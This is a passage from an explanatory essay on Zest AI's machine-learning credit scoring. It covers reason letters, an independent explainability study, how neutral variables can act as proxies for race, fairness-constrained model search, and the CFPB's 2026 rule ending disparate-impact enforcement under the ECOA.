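The lender gets a ranked list of reasons for its refusal letters and something to show its regulators, but the applicant gets much less. Her letter leaves out how many points she lost for each reason and where the lender got its information. It also leaves out that catching up on her phone payments would raise her score to 60, and that the lender would still refuse her.

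The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares her with. If the lender chooses someone who barely passed, with a score of 64 and an equally new bank account, the account is no longer listed among her reasons. Regulators give lenders considerable freedom in choosing the comparison. They also discourage listing more than four reasons, and lenders often use stock phrases such as "length of residence".

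If Merrill's figures are right and each of 500 variables is worth a fifth of 1% of the score, the top five account for 1%. In practice some will matter more than others, and lenders can group related ones together. But Merrill also argued that one wrong variable hardly matters because there are so many. To the extent that he is right, a short list of reasons explains less of the lender's decision.

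### An independent test

The main outside evidence on such software is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school. The researchers tested tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, alongside free alternatives. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of this kind.

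The researchers used the credit bureau records of just over 600,000 people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built models that predicted serious delinquency within two years, the simplest with 44 variables and the most complex with 652. Each tool then had to identify the variables behind individual refusals. The researchers checked whether other applicants who were similar on those variables also tended to be refused. They also tested whether changing those variables in the applicant's favor lowered the predicted risk more than changing randomly chosen ones.

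Some tools passed both checks, even on complex models, but others did no better than random choice. The good tools mostly agreed with one another once the researchers grouped closely related variables, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Their results support Merrill's claim that software can find real reasons inside a complicated model. But a lender can also buy a tool whose reasons are no better than random, and an applicant reading the letter would have no way to tell.

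On its *Fair Lending & Compliance* page, Zest AI publicized its participation in the study by Blattner and colleagues. The study doesn't show whether Zest AI's tool was one of those that performed well, because the researchers hid the companies' identities, changed their code names between sections, and let companies skip parts of the evaluation.

The researchers also could not test the final step, in which a lender turns the variables into the wording of a letter, because the bureau required them to mask some of the variables' names. They used ordinary credit records, so their results provide little evidence about explaining a decision based on web crawls or typing habits.

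They examined whether the reasons given for a refusal could help an applicant get approved within a year. Even with the best tools, changing only a few of the listed variables was unlikely to reverse a refusal. Improving a broader group of related variables was a more plausible way to get approved. Chopra's proposal that lenders give people concrete steps is therefore harder to carry out than it sounds, and a list of four reasons will often not be enough.

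A change in the data may have helped applicants more. In its description for the study, Zest AI said its models use "hundreds of FCRA-compliant attributes". If that is accurate, people can request and dispute much of the information behind their scores, something ZestFinance's early applicants could not rely on being able to do.

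## Could the model discriminate through proxies, and does the company's remedy work?

Critics worried about proxies, which are neutral-looking variables that can stand in for race. They did not accuse ZestFinance of using race itself, which would have been plainly illegal. An applicant could see every fact in her file, find them all correct, and still not know whether the model turned down people of her race more often than others.

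Hurley and Adebayo thought that a sophisticated algorithm could combine neutral facts into a substitute for race or gender, and so get around discrimination law without anyone intending it. Yu and colleagues described a simpler route. Data gathered over the internet comes with an IP address, the number that identifies a connection, which can indicate a zip code, which in turn can indicate race and income. Their evidence that companies made such inferences came from retail. The Wall Street Journal had found that Staples, the office supply store, charged different prices depending on the zip code it inferred from a customer's IP address. A lender hardly needs to infer a zip code this way, because applicants usually give their home address. But deleting the zip code from a model may achieve little if the IP address is still there.

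### How a model recovers race

A lender trains its model on past loans, and the model gives weight to anything that helps predict default. If one group defaulted more often, perhaps because its members had less in savings to fall back on, any variable that helps tell the groups apart will also help predict default, even if the lender leaves race out of the data.

Yu and colleagues reported that 48% of Latinos and 30% of whites went online only by phone. If a lender had equal numbers of Latino and white applicants, and 30% of the Latino applicants and 20% of the white applicants defaulted regardless of how they went online, phone-only applicants would still default slightly more often than the others (26% against 24%), because a larger share of them would be Latino. A model without race data would count phone-only access against every applicant who relied on it, including white applicants,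 even though it wouldn't help predict repayment once ethnicity was known.

Phone use is a weak clue on its own. At this lender, learning that an applicant goes online only by phone raises the chance that they are Latino from 50% to 62%. But weak clues add up. Phone-only access is 1.6 times as common among Latinos as among whites, so an applicant who matches on ten unrelated clues of that strength is Latino with odds of

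1.6^10 ≈ 110 to 1

or about 99%. If the lender deletes one of the ten, the odds fall to 69 to 1, which is still about 99%. Few people would match on all ten, and real clues overlap, so a real model would recover less than this. ZestFinance's models, however, had tens of thousands of metavariables to work with.

None of the critics tested ZestFinance's model for bias. Yu and colleagues wrote that undisclosed algorithms made it "impossible" to analyze such scores for racial impact. That is a little too strong, because a basic test needs only the lending decisions and the applicants' race. Outside researchers had neither, but a regulator could have obtained the decisions without the code. Some of the inputs that Merrill and reporters described could plausibly act as proxies. Frequent moves are more common among renters, and how people use capital letters may reflect their schooling or first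 language. These are good reasons to test the model, but they don't establish whether it was biased.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the imaginary lender refuses everyone who goes online only by phone and approves everyone else. It will approve 52% of Latino applicants and 70% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, which generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it was less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Lenders borrowed it as a rule of thumb, but it has never been the legal standard under the ECOA.

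It is a crude measure. Yu and colleagues put phone-only access among Black Americans at 39%, so the same policy would approve 61% of them and pass with a ratio of 0.87. A lender that approves most people can also pass while refusing one group far more often than another. In written testimony to Congress in July 2024, de Vere cited figures showing that one in five Black Americans had a FICO score below 620, compared with one in 19 whites. A lender that approved everyone above that line would have a ratio of about 0.84 but would refuse Black applicants nearly four times as often. A lender as selective as ZestFinance, which turned away about two-thirds of applicants, would fail with approval rates of 30% and 38%.

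De Vere's figures also support the company's case, because they show a large racial gap in conventional scores. ZestFinance's model should therefore be compared with those scores, and critics had no data on whether its gap was larger or smaller.

### What an applicant had to prove

In 2014, Yu and colleagues explained how a disparate-impact claim worked under the ECOA. The applicant had to identify a specific policy and show that it caused disproportionate harm to a protected group. The lender could then defend itself by showing "a demonstrable relationship" between the policy and creditworthiness. The applicant could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that served the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

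The lender can establish its defense more easily than it might seem. In the invented example, phone-only applicants default more often, and the lender can show the court that correlation. A stricter test would be whether phone use predicts default among Latino and white applicants separately, which it does not in this example.

Yu and colleagues added that a variable must relate to creditworthiness, not to another goal such as maximum profit. That requirement could have been a problem for ZestFinance, which sometimes lent to people it expected to default. Yu and colleagues also doubted that web searches or IP addresses would qualify, because nobody had given an understandable reason why such data should measure creditworthiness. By contrast, the link between paying past bills and paying future ones is obvious.

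Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, questioned how much weight such reasons should carry. They cited Hurley and Adebayo's discussion of ZestFinance when describing lenders that consider how quickly a person scrolls through a web page. They found that US regulators want alternative data to have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, but have asked for a sufficient, substantial, logical, close or significant one. It is easy to make up a reason after finding a correlation. If a model linked breakfast to repayment, someone could suggest that coffee drinkers are more alert and so pay their bills on time. ZestFinance's "prudence" metavariable, which penalized people for skipping the terms and conditions, may have had no better basis.

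Kesari and Verstraete wanted regulators to test whether a variable really predicts repayment, and not to let a plausible story settle the matter. Prediction does not settle whether a variable is fair, either. They thought medical debt probably does predict default, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, decided in January 2025 to ban it from credit scoring because it considered it unfair to penalize people for falling ill. (A federal court later struck down the ban.)

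Merrill's inability to explain the pattern with capital letters did not make it useless or biased. But testing for accuracy will not detect a proxy, since a variable that stands in for race can predict default quite well.

### The company's reply

In 2017, MIT Technology Review reported ZestFinance's answer that its system assessed 100,000 data points for each borrower and that no single one was decisive. This does not address Hurley and Adebayo's concern about combinations of data points, which can identify a group even when none of them matters much alone.

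ZestFinance's second answer was better. It said it ran an algorithm that the CFPB used to check for discrimination, and also looked for unexpected correlations with traits that lenders may not consider. The algorithm was probably BISG, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Lenders need an estimate because they generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications. Like proxies, BISG works because ordinary facts about people reveal a lot about their race. The company's checks therefore targeted the right problem, but the magazine reported no results from them.

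By 2024, de Vere was offering lenders a remedy as well as a test. He told Congress that lenders used to make models fairer by removing biased variables, which made the models less accurate. He said Zest AI's software could instead adjust the variables in "hundreds of permutations" and show lenders how little accuracy they might give up to approve more people from all backgrounds. He criticized unnamed competitors for stopping at "fair enough" when a fairer model was available. He still wanted lenders to review each input and remove potential proxies, and he warned that unnecessary data could introduce bias.

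De Vere gave no formula, but one common way to run such a search is to train models that minimize

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is the weight placed on fairness. At λ = 0 the software cares only about accuracy. At higher values it accepts more errors in return for a smaller gap. The lender trains a model at each of many values and picks one. The software uses race, or an estimate of it, to build and compare the models, but the finished model doesn't need it to score anyone.

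Suppose the imaginary lender has 1,000 Latino and 1,000 white applicants and wants to keep making 1,220 loans. If approved borrowers in each group default at the rates given earlier, 30% and 20%, a search might produce these options:

| Model | Latino approvals | White approvals | Ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse phone-only applicants | 520 | 700 | 0.74 | 296 |
| Alternative A | 550 | 670 | 0.82 | 299 |
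| Alternative B | 590 | 630 | 0.94 | 303 |

Alternative A leads to three more defaults than the original policy, which would cost the lender $900 on loans of $300 if those borrowers repay nothing. With so small a loss, it would be hard to argue that the original policy was necessary. Alternative B leads to seven more defaults than the original policy, or a loss of $2,100 on the same assumption, and whether it serves the lender "about as well" is a matter of judgment. Because the number of loans is fixed, each extra Latino approval means one fewer white approval. A model that predicts better for everyone could avoid some of that conflict, and Zest AI argues that its models predict better.

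### Limits of the search

The search can only reduce a gap the lender can measure. If the lender's estimates of race put 20% of people in the wrong group, the imaginary phone-only policy will appear to approve about 56% of Latinos and 66% of whites. The ratio between those approval rates will appear to be 0.84, so the lender may never start a search.

A model can also look fairer than it is by chance. In a test on 500 people from each group, the measured gap in approval rates will typically be off by about three percentage points. If a lender compares 200 models with the same true gap and unrelated errors, the one with the smallest measured gap will look about eight points fairer than it is. Real models built from the same data make similar errors, so the effect will usually be smaller, but the lender should still check its choice on applicants it did not use in the search.

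A search like this also counts every approval as a benefit. That makes sense for a mortgage at an ordinary rate, but less so for a Spotloan at 390%. If ZestFinance had closed a racial gap in Spotloan approvals, more people from minority groups would have ended up with very expensive debt.

There is little public evidence on how well Zest AI's own search works. De Vere's testimony gives several figures on accuracy, including a claim that the technology would have been 34% more accurate at predicting defaults during the Great Recession, but none on how much a search narrowed the gap between groups. De Vere wrote that recent research had "thoroughly analyzed" the company's approach to accuracy and fairness, and cited work from Harvard Business School and the FinRegLab study, whose results were anonymous. Customers may have seen good results in private, but applicants cannot check them.

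### Disparate impact after July 2026

De Vere also told Congress in 2024 that regulators expected lenders to search thoroughly for less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB no longer expects this, and it explains why in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule it published on April 22. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

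The old regulation had recognized an "effects test" for lending since 1977, and the CFPB had reaffirmed in an earlier bulletin that disparate impact "remains applicable" under the ECOA. Under the new text, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the act does not provide for that test. Neutral criteria that work as proxies are still illegal if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. The rule no longer covers unintentional proxies, which were Hurley and Adebayo's main concern.

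The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws that refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other protected traits, and the CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to effects.

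Opponents, who submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, had good counterarguments. A 1976 Senate report on the ECOA stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court had also allowed disparate-impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, even though that section has no language about effects. The CFPB replied that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that the ECOA has no similar provision. Opponents also argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove when a lender uses an AI-driven model. The CFPB generally answered policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law."

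The courts have not settled whether the ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, two have assumed so without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled. The statute has not changed, and a judge can disagree with the CFPB about what it means. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule changes, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The NCLC is among their lawyers. The suit is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

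For now, lenders have much less reason to fear federal regulators. Citron and Pasquale had wanted the Federal Trade Commission to test scoring systems for bias, but it has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mortgage lenders still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws recognize disparate impact for other loans. The Fair Housing Act would not have covered an ordinary Spotloan, and Spotloan's tribal lender denied that state law applied to it.

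Some lenders may now see a risk in searching for a fairer model. The CFPB objected that disparate-impact liability could push lenders to consider race when they design their policies, and the search involves comparing results by race. Industry groups asked the agency to confirm that lenders could still estimate the makeup of their applicant pool. Even if they can, acting on a gap is riskier than measuring it, because a lender that picks Alternative A for approving more Latinos might have to explain why it did not intend to favor them.

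Cautious lenders still have a reason to search. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the ECOA, so a court that reads the act differently could end up judging a 2026 lending decision. But a rejected applicant would need to know how the model had treated thousands of other people in order to sue.
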